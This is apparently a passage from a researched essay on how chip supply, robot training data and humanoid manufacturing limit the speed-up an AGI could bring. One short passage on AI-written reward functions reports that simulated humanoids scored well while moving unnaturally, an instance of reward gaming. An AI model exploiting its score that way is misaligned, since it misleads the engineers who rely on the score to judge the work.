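Nvidia has since grown much faster than they considered likely. Its data-centre revenue had been rising by about 50% a year, a pace they called "blistering". At that pace, it would have grown from roughly $16 billion a year in early 2023 to about $66 billion a year by mid-2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) gives data-centre revenue of $89 billion for a single quarter, an annual rate of $356 billion. That is about 22 times its early 2023 level, or growth of more than 140% a year.

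Nvidia's revenue gives only a rough estimate of its wafer use, because its prices have changed and it also sells networking equipment. At the 2023 rate of about $800,000 of revenue per wafer, the company would now use about 445,000 wafers a year. If it earns twice as much per wafer, it would use about 220,000. Either way, it has probably reached the table's third level, 200,000 wafers a year, about 12 years earlier than the forecast required. Reaching the next level, 2 million a year, by 2038 would then require growth of only 13–20% a year, so a 50% chance looks too low.

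The forecast for EUV machines, by contrast, was too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited an expectation that ASML would make about 60 in 2023, but it sold only 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, including High-NA models. AI chip sales grew enormously while the supply of the most important machine hardly changed. Higher prices account for part of that growth, and much of the rest must have come from wafers that would otherwise have gone to phones, laptops and other products.

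In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia used roughly 0.5% of leading-edge wafers and that reallocating wafers from other chips could in theory raise its output about a hundredfold. If Nvidia now uses between 220,000 and 445,000 wafers a year, that is 11–22% of the 2 million the world made in 2022. The industry makes more today, so Nvidia's true share is lower, but other companies' AI chips also use some of the supply. Assuming that all AI chips together use 20% of wafers, reallocation could raise their output fivefold at most.

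The industry's own plans were also too low. In early 2026, ASML expected sales of €44–60 billion in 2030. dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) reports that the company now expects €44–45 billion in 2026. Demand rose so quickly that the earlier forecast was out of date within a year, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had called such planning forecasts "literally self-fulfilling".

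Memory has become a second constraint. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and memory makers are using EUV machines for more layers. They accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and ASML expects its sales to them to rise by about 75% over the year. Fouquet said that ASML's leading customers expect demand for their products to exceed supply until at least 2028. A company that secures more wafers for AI processors may therefore be unable to get the memory those processors need.

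### A tenfold rise in AI chips

A government or a group of companies that wants to make ten times as many AI chips as at the end of 2026 could take wafers from other products, get more working chips from each wafer, and build new capacity.

ASML's plans indicate roughly how fast chipmaking capacity will grow. If it sold about 50 standard EUV machines in 2023, the world will have about 350 by the end of 2026 and 545 by the end of 2028, an increase of about 25% a year. The example assumes that this rate continues and AI chips keep their share of the new capacity.

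| Source of extra chips | Change | Increase | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reallocated wafers | AI's share rises from 20% to 60% | 3 times | End of 2028 |
| Better yield | From 75% to 90% | 1.2 times | End of 2028 |
| New fabs and machines | Capacity grows 25% a year | 2.8 times | Mid-2031 |
| All together | | 10 times | Mid-2031 |

Switching existing fabs to AI chips is the quickest way to make more of them, but phone and computer makers have contracts and would bid against the AI companies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a yield of 75% for a large AI chip, so even a perfect yield would add only a third to the number of chips. New fabs would take the longest, so they determine when the expansion is complete.

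An AGI could help improve yield and still barely affect that date. Even so, an expensive AGI would most easily pay for itself by improving yield. On yearly sales of $356 billion, raising yield from 75% to 76% would be worth about $4.7 billion a year if chip prices stayed the same. That would cover 1.9 million hours of AGI work at $2,500 an hour, or 19,000 hours at $250,000 an hour.

To bring the date forward, the AGI would have to speed up the growth of capacity. Suppose it found a way to make every EUV machine in the world 44% faster, as large a gain as the last jump, from 160 to 230 wafers an hour, and the rest of each fab kept up. The tenfold rise would come at the end of 2029 instead of mid-2031, a speed-up of about 1.6. This is optimistic, since engineers would have to develop the upgrade and install it everywhere within three years.

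The date depends even more on the share of wafers that AI chips already use. If that share is 10% rather than 20%, reallocation alone could supply a sixfold rise, and the full tenfold rise could be complete by the end of 2028. If it is 40%, reallocation gives only 1.5 times as many chips, and the tenfold rise takes until 2034. All these dates assume that memory production grows just as fast.

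## Teaching robots with simulation, recorded data and physical trials

Engineers can try a new program on a robot within minutes, whereas they wait months to test a new chip. The delays in robotics come from repetition. A robot may need a great many examples, each trial takes as long as the movement itself, and somebody usually has to put the objects back afterwards. How much an AGI could speed this up depends mostly on how many examples and trials a robot really needs.

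### How a robot learns a skill

Many developers now start with a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They train it on a large, varied collection of recordings, then adjust it with recordings of the job the robot will do. Many of these recordings come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer stores the video and the position of every motor.

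TecnoAndroid's *Robot, la nuova era domestica* describes how Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, trains a model to control robots. The model learns from demonstrations, then from corrections that people make while the robot works, and finally from practice on its own. In the company's tests, the resulting model did more than twice as well as earlier versions on jobs such as folding clothes and making coffee.

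| Step | What it mainly takes | How an AGI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the robot and writing its software | Thinking | Do nearly all of it |
| Recording demonstrations | Robot-hours and people's time | Choose what to record |
| Training the model | Computing power | Find better algorithms |
| Practice in simulation | Computing power, once the simulator exists | Build the simulator and the scoring rules |
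| Trials on hardware | Robot-hours | Make do with fewer trials |
| Working out why a trial failed | Thinking | Do most of it, if the recordings show the cause |

Developers can now buy some of these steps. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that trains the company's latest model on a customer's recordings and runs it over the internet. The customer's remaining work is mostly recording, testing and correction, the steps that need robots.

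### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much AI helps people work with an unfamiliar robot. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them experienced in robotics, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot's camera and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The team without Claude believed incorrect claims online and gave up on the easiest way to connect until the organisers gave it a hint. That team wrote its control program faster, but the program was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

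In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

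That is 19 to 38 times as fast, but those tasks consisted mostly of reading documentation and writing code. Claude failed at the task that depended most on physical feedback: it could move the robot behind the ball but couldn't control it well enough to bring the ball back. The experiment also left out low-level control, such as how the motors move the legs. An experienced roboticist would probably have beaten both human teams, which would make the ratio smaller. If connecting the hardware takes one week of a six-month project, removing that week makes the project only 1.04 times as fast.

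### Scoring rules written by AI

In simulation, a robot can learn by trial and error. A program called a *reward function* scores each attempt, for example by adding points for distance walked and subtracting them for wasted energy. Good reward functions are hard to write because training favors whatever behavior raises the score, even if the engineer wanted something else.

Nvidia's *Eureka* (2023) used a language model to write reward functions in batches. It trained a robot in simulation with each function, then gave the model a summary of the results to use in writing the next batch. The rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one collection and on 15 of 20 tasks in another that tested dexterity.

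Those results were in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots, including a successor called DrEureka. DrEureka also chose simulation settings, such as how much friction should vary during training, so that the robot would not depend on one exact value. A robot dog trained on a reward from the original method did not walk on real ground. With DrEureka's best version, the robot walked at 1.83 metres a second, compared with 1.32 with a version that people had designed.

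More recent agents also write the simulated environment and the training code. Robots trained with one such system, HARBOR, succeeded in four to nine of ten real trials per task when they were trained in any of three simulators, but in at most two when they were trained in a fourth. High scores can also be misleading. In a comparison of reward-writing methods, nine of 67 simulated humanoids scored well at walking or crawling, but human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

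The language model already accounts for little of the cost of this work. Li and colleagues report that a full run of Eurekaverse, which writes obstacle courses for robot dogs, spends about $15 on its language model and uses eight graphics processors for about 24 hours. Those processors would cost $480 even at the H100 price of $2.50 an hour each. One hour of an AGI at $2,500 would therefore cost about as much as five complete runs. To be worth using here, the AGI would have to pick out the right candidate courses without training a robot on each.

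### The sim-to-real gap

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a robot tries on real hardware what it learned in simulation. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the gap is small for robots that walk or fly but large for robots that handle objects. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, gives three reasons:

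- *Contact.* The places where a gripper touches an object change constantly, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether the robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
- *Deformation.* Materials bend and compress by small amounts that matter. A soft object such as a shirt is harder still, because it can take so many shapes.
- *Friction.* It depends on microscopic details of the surface, which engineers can hardly measure.

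Wear adds to the problem because it changes the parts' friction and fit over time, and a simulator can include it only after someone has measured it on real parts.

Simulated cameras can also be inaccurate. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to make a robot plug in a charger. One agent refined its program through ten rounds of simulation, but the program then failed all 30 real trials. The robot couldn't even grasp the plug, probably because the simulated images were too clean and the simulated depth camera lacked the real one's blind spot at close range.

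Another agent worked on the real robot from the start and used simulation only to answer particular questions. Its program succeeded in all 30 trials after 2.6 hours of development. Without any simulation, development took 3.7 hours and the program succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. Each method had only one run, so the difference between these two could be luck, but the complete failure had an identifiable cause.

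Simulation can also do better than teleoperation. In Li and colleagues' PyRUA-DataFarm system, an agent rebuilds a task in simulation from a single recording of the real robot, and a video model then makes the result look like real footage. Robots trained on 100 simulated examples succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for robots trained on 100 teleoperated examples. Under an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the figures were 87 and 46. Setting up each task cost $21, and each further example cost 80 cents. The test covered only five tasks, but it is good evidence that simulation can replace some robot-hours even when the robot has to handle objects.

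Some failures that look like a poor grasp of physics come from missing sensors. In another experiment in the survey, programs that could read the force on a robot's arm opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten trials of each task. With the same AI model and instructions but no force readings, the programs opened the drawer four times and turned the handle once.

### Agents that run their own robot experiments

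Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, also let AI agents run the physical trials. They built eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and a coding agent. People first helped the agents program an automatic reset and a test of success. Then, without human help, the agents read the literature, changed the training code, ran trials and copied each other's best ideas.

The robots reached success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as inserting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, although they could try up to eight times before a trial counted as a failure. The real world was much harder than simulation. All three AI models compared learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but only one did so on real robots.

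In the same experiment, going from one robot and one agent to eight of each cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. These speed-ups of roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times fit raising the number of robots and agents to an exponent of about 0.4, the value used earlier to illustrate duplicated research. Robots stood idle while agents read logs and wrote code, and they did so for longer in the larger fleet because the agents spent more time studying each other's work.

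This would be expensive with a high-cost AGI. In the pin task, eight agents finished in less than half the time one agent took, but they used more than eight times as many tokens per minute, so the total token cost roughly tripled or more.

A better arrangement is to pay an AGI once to write a program that robots can then run without it. The final programs in *ACE-CaP-0* run without any AI agent. They succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%) across eight tasks, and people reset the scene at most ten times per task during development. If an AGI charged for all 2.6 hours spent developing the charger program, it would cost $6,500 at $2,500 an hour or $650,000 at $250,000 an hour. For a company with 1,000 robots doing the same job, the larger sum would be $650 per robot.

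The agents still benefited from physical demonstrations by people. When an agent could ask a person to guide the robot's arms through the charger task, the program succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, compared with 18 when the agent had only written advice. An AGI might also benefit from such demonstrations, even if it knew everything ever written about plugs.

### Whether robots lack 100,000 years of data

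In his best-known argument, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings, collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

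Goldberg doesn't think internet video can fill the gap in robot training data soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover precise finger movements from a flat image. He proposes building useful robots with conventional engineering and having them collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from robots sorting parcels. Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but disputes how soon. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview with him from January 2026, makes the same case. The Robot Report describes other roboticists as split between those who want more data for humanoid robots and those who prefer conventional engineering.

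Generalist AI, a company that trains robot models, claims that data no longer limits robotics. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of recordings and more than 10,000 new hours a week. By April 2026 the company had trained its next model, GEN-1, on half a million hours, according to The Robot Report. Much of this data was collected without robots, by people wearing pincers that recorded their movements as they worked, according to a news report quoted in Instapundit's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

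Half a million hours is about 57 years, far more than the single year Goldberg knew of but still less than 0.1% of his target. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would take about 1,700 years to collect the rest. If its weekly rate doubled every year, Generalist would take ten or eleven years. So Generalist has shown that collection can be much faster than Goldberg assumed, but its claim holds only if robots need far less data than chatbots did.

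Its main evidence is a *power law*, a formula in which each tenfold increase in data cuts the model's error by the same proportion:

error = (C / D)^α

D is the amount of data, and C and α are constants that the company fits to each task. Halving the error would take ten times the data if α were 0.3, but about 1,000 times if α were 0.1. The error is the difference between the model's predicted movements and recorded ones, which is only loosely related to whether the robot finishes the job. Generalist did find that increasing the amount of general data raised success rates on real robots, but its best results also used more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

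The need for such task recordings seems to be falling quickly. Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026) reports that GEN-1 uses about one hour of robot data per new task. The journalist Li reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (2026) that GEN-1 raised the average success rate on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%. GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no retraining. Li points out that such a short demonstration can't teach a robot how to grip and can only show the model what to do with skills it already has.

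Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that can combine skills from different tasks. The model folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder reports that this matched experienced operators steering that robot for the first time. According to BusinessGhana, the model succeeded at using an air fryer only 5% of the time at first, but 95% of the time after researchers spent half an hour improving the instructions. An AGI could help with this kind of work, which takes thinking but no new data.

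General-purpose AI can also control robots with little or no robot training. Li and colleagues' system, AMP1, has such a model write code to move a robot arm. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, it scored 85.6% on a benchmark where the best robot-trained model scored 51%. With Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on real tasks, compared with 49 and 30 for two robot-trained models. Only AMP1 could recover from robot errors in that test, but it still succeeded in 94 trials without this advantage. These results are probably the strongest evidence against the 100,000-year target, because they suggest that a model can learn much of what a robot needs from text, images and code.

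Tests in unfamiliar homes have also grown. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence presented a model that could clean kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, after training on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots and a larger mix of data from other sources. Leaving out the data from stationary robots in other homes cut the share of instructions the robot followed from 86% to 66%. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure rented 30 homes and had its humanoid do chores in them without new training. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video but no success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the robot failed.

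Most of these figures come from companies that chose their own tasks, but independent benchmarks have problems too. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found 22 bugs in seven of them. After repairs, one method's score on part of a benchmark rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. Even a true 99% success rate is too low for some work, as Generalist admits. A robot that handles 1,000 objects a day would make about ten mistakes a day at that rate.

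Robots already do simple jobs after training on much less than Goldberg's 100,000 years of data, so that figure is a poor estimate of what those jobs require. It may still be a reasonable warning about general-purpose robots that rarely fail, since nobody has built one and measured how much data it took.

### One million robot-hours

A company running 1,000 robots for 4,000 hours a year each would produce 4 million robot-hours a year. It would need three months to produce one million hours, twice what GEN-1 used, and 219 years to produce Goldberg's 100,000 years, or 876 million hours. If manufacturers could supply 100,000 robots, the larger fleet would need 2.2 years to produce Goldberg's total.

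| Data needed | 1,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours | 3 months | About a day |
| 87.6 million hours (10,000 years) | 22 years | 2.6 months |
| 876 million hours (100,000 years) | 219 years | 2.2 years |

The disagreement between Goldberg and his opponents matters much less to somebody with a very large fleet, because robots can record data in parallel. A hundred robots can record in one hour as many hours of data as one robot can in 100. Recording has to happen in sequence only where engineers must see the results of one round before they can plan the next.

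If an AGI needed only a tenth of the data, the time would also fall to a tenth. An AGI that steered the robots itself would not save time in the same way, since an hour of recording takes an hour whoever is steering. It would replace the human operators, and its price would decide whether that made sense:

| Price of steering | 1 million hours | 87.6 million hours | 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
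| $25 an hour | $25 million | $2.2 billion | $22 billion |
| $2,500 an hour | $2.5 billion | $219 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| $250,000 an hour | $250 billion | $22 trillion | $219 trillion |

A budget of $1 billion would pay an AGI at $2,500 an hour to steer 1,000 robots for about five weeks. At $250,000 an hour, the same budget would pay it to steer one robot for one year.

Human operators would cost far less than an AGI. About 200,000 people could keep 100,000 robots busy, and at $25 an hour they would record the full 876 million hours for $22 billion, less than 25% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. They would finish in 2.2 years. By then, an AGI that started at $2,500 an hour would still cost about $70 an hour, even if its price had fallen fivefold each year.

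An AGI could instead step in only when a robot gets stuck, as remote staff already do for some robots. If it steered for one minute in each hour, it would add $42 to the cost of a robot-hour if the AGI cost $2,500 an hour, and about $4,200 if it cost $250,000 an hour. A person paid $25 an hour would add 42 cents. To justify the extra cost, the AGI would have to rescue robots that people couldn't, or learn so much from each rescue that the robots soon needed fewer.

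An expensive AGI is better used to reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose 4,000 hours of its work, costing $1 billion in total, produced a training method that needed 87.6 million hours of recordings instead of 876 million. That would save nearly $20 billion in operators' pay and, with 100,000 robots, about two years. The savings in pay alone would justify the spending if the chance of success was above about 5%. But if people would have found the method anyway, the AGI's work is worth only what is gained by having the method sooner.

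Reducing the data a project needs does not shorten the whole project by the same factor. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a new robot model: three months of thinking, five of recording, two of training and two of trials. Ten times as many robots would cut the recording from five months to half a month. With the exponent of 0.4 from the eight-robot experiment, the trials would shrink only from two months to 0.8.

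| Change | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| A tenth of the data | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Ten times the robots | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Faster thinking and a tenth of the data | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| All three | 3.2 | 3.8 |

On a fixed budget, an AGI at $250,000 an hour would hardly make the thinking faster, so its best realistic speedup in this example is 1.6 times, from needing less data. A cheap AGI could reach 2.5 times. Buying more robots would speed up the work more than either faster thinking or less data alone, so an AGI has to achieve more than the same money spent on robots. With all three changes, the work would take 3.2 months, including two months of computer training, and robotics would face the same shortage of chips as algorithm research.

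## Building robots in large numbers

Robots can learn faster in larger fleets, but manufacturers must first build those fleets. They shipped about 13,000 *humanoids* (robots with a roughly human shape) worldwide in 2025, according to the consultancy Omdia, cited in *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (People's Daily Online, 2026). That is far below the 40 million a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders envisioned.

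### Output and prices in 2026

The research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 for the full year. The total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), so the forecast looks realistic.

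Other counts of humanoid shipments in the first half differ by a factor of two. The firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, as Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. These organizations may define a humanoid differently.

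Few of these robots do factory work. IT之家 reports that most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places, while factories and warehouses are still running trials. Toyota has seven humanoids working in a Canadian plant, according to Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026).

Companies' targets are far above what they have shipped. The table compares Omdia's figures for 2025 with targets collected in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* and later reports.

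| Company | Target | Shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5,000 in 2025, at least 50,000 in 2026 | 150–500 |
| Figure | "A path to" 100,000 by 2029 | 150–500 |
| Agility | A factory able to build over 10,000 a year | 150–500 |
| UBTech | 5,000 of its industrial Walker S model in 2026 | 1,000 of all models |

Tesla started making its Optimus robot on a production line only in October 2026. It aims to make 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Tesla has published no output, order or sales figures for Optimus and doesn't expect to deliver the robot to other companies until about the end of 2027, 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

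Toyota thinks it may need 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be ordinary industrial machines. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that the company has not approved a budget.

Humanoid robot prices are already low. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a price of about $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1 and a reported target price of $20,000 for Optimus. The market leader, AgiBot, had revenue of about $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026). If all of it came from the 9,700 robots AgiBot shipped, the average price was about $31,000.

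### Scarce parts

易 reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the weakest part of the supply chain will limit output. Tesla considers the hands the hardest piece of hardware because they need custom gears and must survive long use.

Each joint needs an *actuator*, a unit that usually combines a motor, gears and sensors. Some actuators also use precision screws to turn the motor's rotation into straight-line motion, and compact motors need strong magnets. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe an early design of Optimus that could move in 50 independent ways. If each needs its own actuator, making a million robots a year would take 50 million actuators, and making 100 million would take 5 billion.

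Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla expects Optimus to be its hardest product to scale up, because humanoids have no supply chain of their own. This may be less true in China. An expert quoted in People's Daily Online's *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) partly credits the country's supply chains for its lead.

Batteries are a smaller problem for robots than for cars. According to Benjamin Todd, Optimus draws 300 watts, so it needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour shift. Batteries for 100 million such robots would hold as much energy as those of 4 million electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour packs. But robot makers would have to compete for batteries, since Tesla says battery supply already limits its vehicle production.

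### What an AGI without a body could speed up

AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up a supply chain are "entirely separate challenges". An AGI could help with all three from a data centre. It could redesign a robot's hand to use fewer parts, or parts that ordinary machine tools can make. It could also search for suppliers, plan the factory, and write instructions for assembly workers.

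The physical work would still take time:

- *Tooling.* Suppliers have to make the moulds, cutting tools and assembly machines, and engineers have to install and adjust them.
- *Durability testing.* A robot running day and night needs 2.3 years to reach 20,000 hours. Testing a hundred robots at once reveals early faults sooner, but none of them ages faster. Heavier loads can speed up wear, though engineers then have to show that the parts fail as they would in normal use.
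- *Certification.* A regulator may want test results before it lets a strong machine work beside people.
- *Mining.* A new mine takes years to open, although a design that uses less of a scarce metal can reduce the need for one.

Suppose it takes 30 months to get from a working prototype to steady production: 9 for redesign and planning, 12 for tooling and 9 for durability testing. If an AGI did the redesign and planning instantly, the project would take 21 months, making it about 1.4 times as fast. To do better, the AGI would have to find a design that needs simpler tools or fewer rounds of testing.

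A high-cost AGI could pay for itself by making robots slightly cheaper to mass-produce. Cutting costs by 1% would save $200 million a year for a project building a million robots a year at $20,000 each. That would pay for 80,000 hours of AGI work at $2,500 an hour, or 800 hours at $250,000 an hour. The AGI would be too expensive to supervise assembly workers, so it should write their instructions once and leave daily questions to people or cheaper AI.

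### The essay's 60%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots would be available in large numbers by 2043, assuming that AGI already existed and cost less than $25 an hour. They expected robots to become capable enough and were more worried about cost and scale.

They allowed $10 of the $25 an hour for the robot's body. They assumed that a body would last 20,000 hours, which is between the lifetimes of a long-haul truck (about 12,000 hours) and a computer-controlled milling machine (about 30,000). A body could therefore cost up to $200,000, which was also their rough guess at the price of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. If robots did 800 billion hours of work a year, about 8% of the world total, 40 million of them would wear out and need replacing each year.

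Today's prices are well within that limit, but nobody has shown that the robots last. A $31,000 robot has to work only 3,100 hours to bring the cost of its body down to $10 an hour. Poor durability would be a bigger problem for production than for cost, because if robots wore out after 3,100 hours, the same amount of work would use up about 260 million of them a year.

Robot production would have to grow about 800-fold, from 50,000 in 2026 to 40 million in 2042, the last full year before the essay's deadline. That is about 52% a year, or a doubling every 20 months. Tesla grew faster. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that it took 13 years to get from its first model, made in very small numbers, to a million cars a year. If it started at 500 a year, its output doubled about every 14 months. But Tesla was a single company in an industry that already had suppliers, and a whole industry may find it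 harder to grow that fast.

The 60% estimate now looks somewhat low based on price and output alone. But it also has to reflect the chance that robots never become reliable enough for most manual jobs, and most of the robots shipped in 2026 don't do manual jobs.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought argues in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI could make industry grow far faster than it ever has, in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots do the physical work and build more robots and factories. Forethought estimates that this robot economy could double about once a year with present technology. In the third, which depends on nanotechnology, very small machines would build things.

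Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reaches a similar figure for the second stage by another method. He starts with 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the machines and buildings each one uses. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, which the economy then has to make. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested their output.

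In this calculation, physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. It grows so fast because the supply of new workers no longer limits how quickly factories can be added. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Even if the robot economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

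These rates describe an economy that is already automated, and reaching that point would take longer. In Binder's model of the transition, total economic output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two more to double again. But robot production grows from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years.

Binder disputes the usual objection that a shortage would stop the growth. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, Binder argues, so even much more expensive minerals would slow growth only a little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so a lack of workers would not limit production until it had grown 20-fold.

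These replies are good for the long run but less convincing for the first few years. A table with 402 industries can't show a shortage of one kind of gear, and people freed from office work can't immediately start making precision gears. Binder himself expects machine tools to be scarce at first.

A high-cost AGI would not set off this explosion. Binder's case for it depends on the assumption that AGI costs no more than the workers it replaces. He calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks of continuous work. If the robot needed a $2,500-an-hour AGI to control it, it would lose $2,470 an hour. Forethought's first stage also depends on AI advice cheap enough for ordinary workers to use all day. An expensive AGI could contribute only by making robots that run on cheaper AI, or by lowering its own price.

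### Converting car factories

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates that existing car factories could be converted to make about a billion robots a year. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms in total. If the factories could produce half that weight in robots of 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds up. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, since American carmakers switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years in the Second World War.

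Todd also expects prices to fall by about 20% each time production doubles. Ten doublings would then cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000.

Readers discussing *How quickly could robots scale up?* online objected that people would still want cars and that a robot has more motors and joints than a car. Todd answered that half the factories could still make half a billion robots a year, but accepted that the extra difficulty might halve the output.

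Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. One reader pointed out that robots don't need the giant casting presses used for cars, and took this as a sign that robots are easier to build. But this also means some of a car factory's most expensive equipment would be useless for making robots. A commenter on Todd's essay argued that suppliers would be the main bottleneck and that every robot would need careful calibration after assembly, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

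Another reader compared a robot working 20 hours a day to a car driven a million miles in three years, and estimated the robot's yearly maintenance at 220% of its price. At that rate, maintaining a $10,000 robot would cost about $3 an hour, which would make robots several times as expensive to run as Todd expected, but still cheap.

Tesla has now tried converting a car line to make robots. The last Model S and Model X cars left their line in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and Tesla announced the first production Optimus robots on 21 October, according to Infobae. Five and a half months is very fast, but Tesla designed the new line for a million robots a year and says it is still in its initial ramp-up. The case shows that a carmaker can replace a line quickly, though the supply of parts may take much longer to catch up.

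### Years to reach 100 million robots a year

If the world makes 50,000 humanoids in 2026, output has to grow 2,000-fold, or about 11 doublings, to reach 100 million a year. The last column of the table starts instead from 5,000, the number of industrial robots UBTech expects to ship, because most of today's humanoids may be a poor basis for factory work.

| Output doubles every | 50,000 to 40 million | 50,000 to 100 million | 5,000 to 100 million |
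|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 years | 5.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 1 year | 9.6 years | 11 years | 14.3 years |
| 2 years | 19.3 years | 22 years | 28.6 years |

Starting from 50,000 robots in 2026, the industry would reach 100 million around 2032, 2037 or 2048, depending on the doubling time. The disagreement over how many robots shipped in 2026 hardly matters, because starting with twice as many would bring each date forward by only one doubling time.

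Humanoid output has recently doubled about every six months, but from a very small base. One reader in the discussion of Todd's essay estimated, after a brief look at the data, that production of combat aircraft rose tenfold in one or two years early in the Second World War, which is a doubling every four to seven months. Growth then slowed to about a doubling a year. The wartime record supports a six-month doubling time for a year or two, but not for more than five years.

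Construction times also make it hard to keep doubling output every six months. Todd says that Tesla can build a very large factory in about two years. At that growth rate, a company starting such a factory today would have to plan for 16 times today's output by the time it opened. Few investors would pay for that before the robots had proved useful. Converting existing factories would shorten the wait.

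Tesla's car production and the later wartime years both support a doubling time of about one year. Smart Analytics Global expects slightly slower growth, from about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 to half a million in 2030, or a doubling every 16 months.

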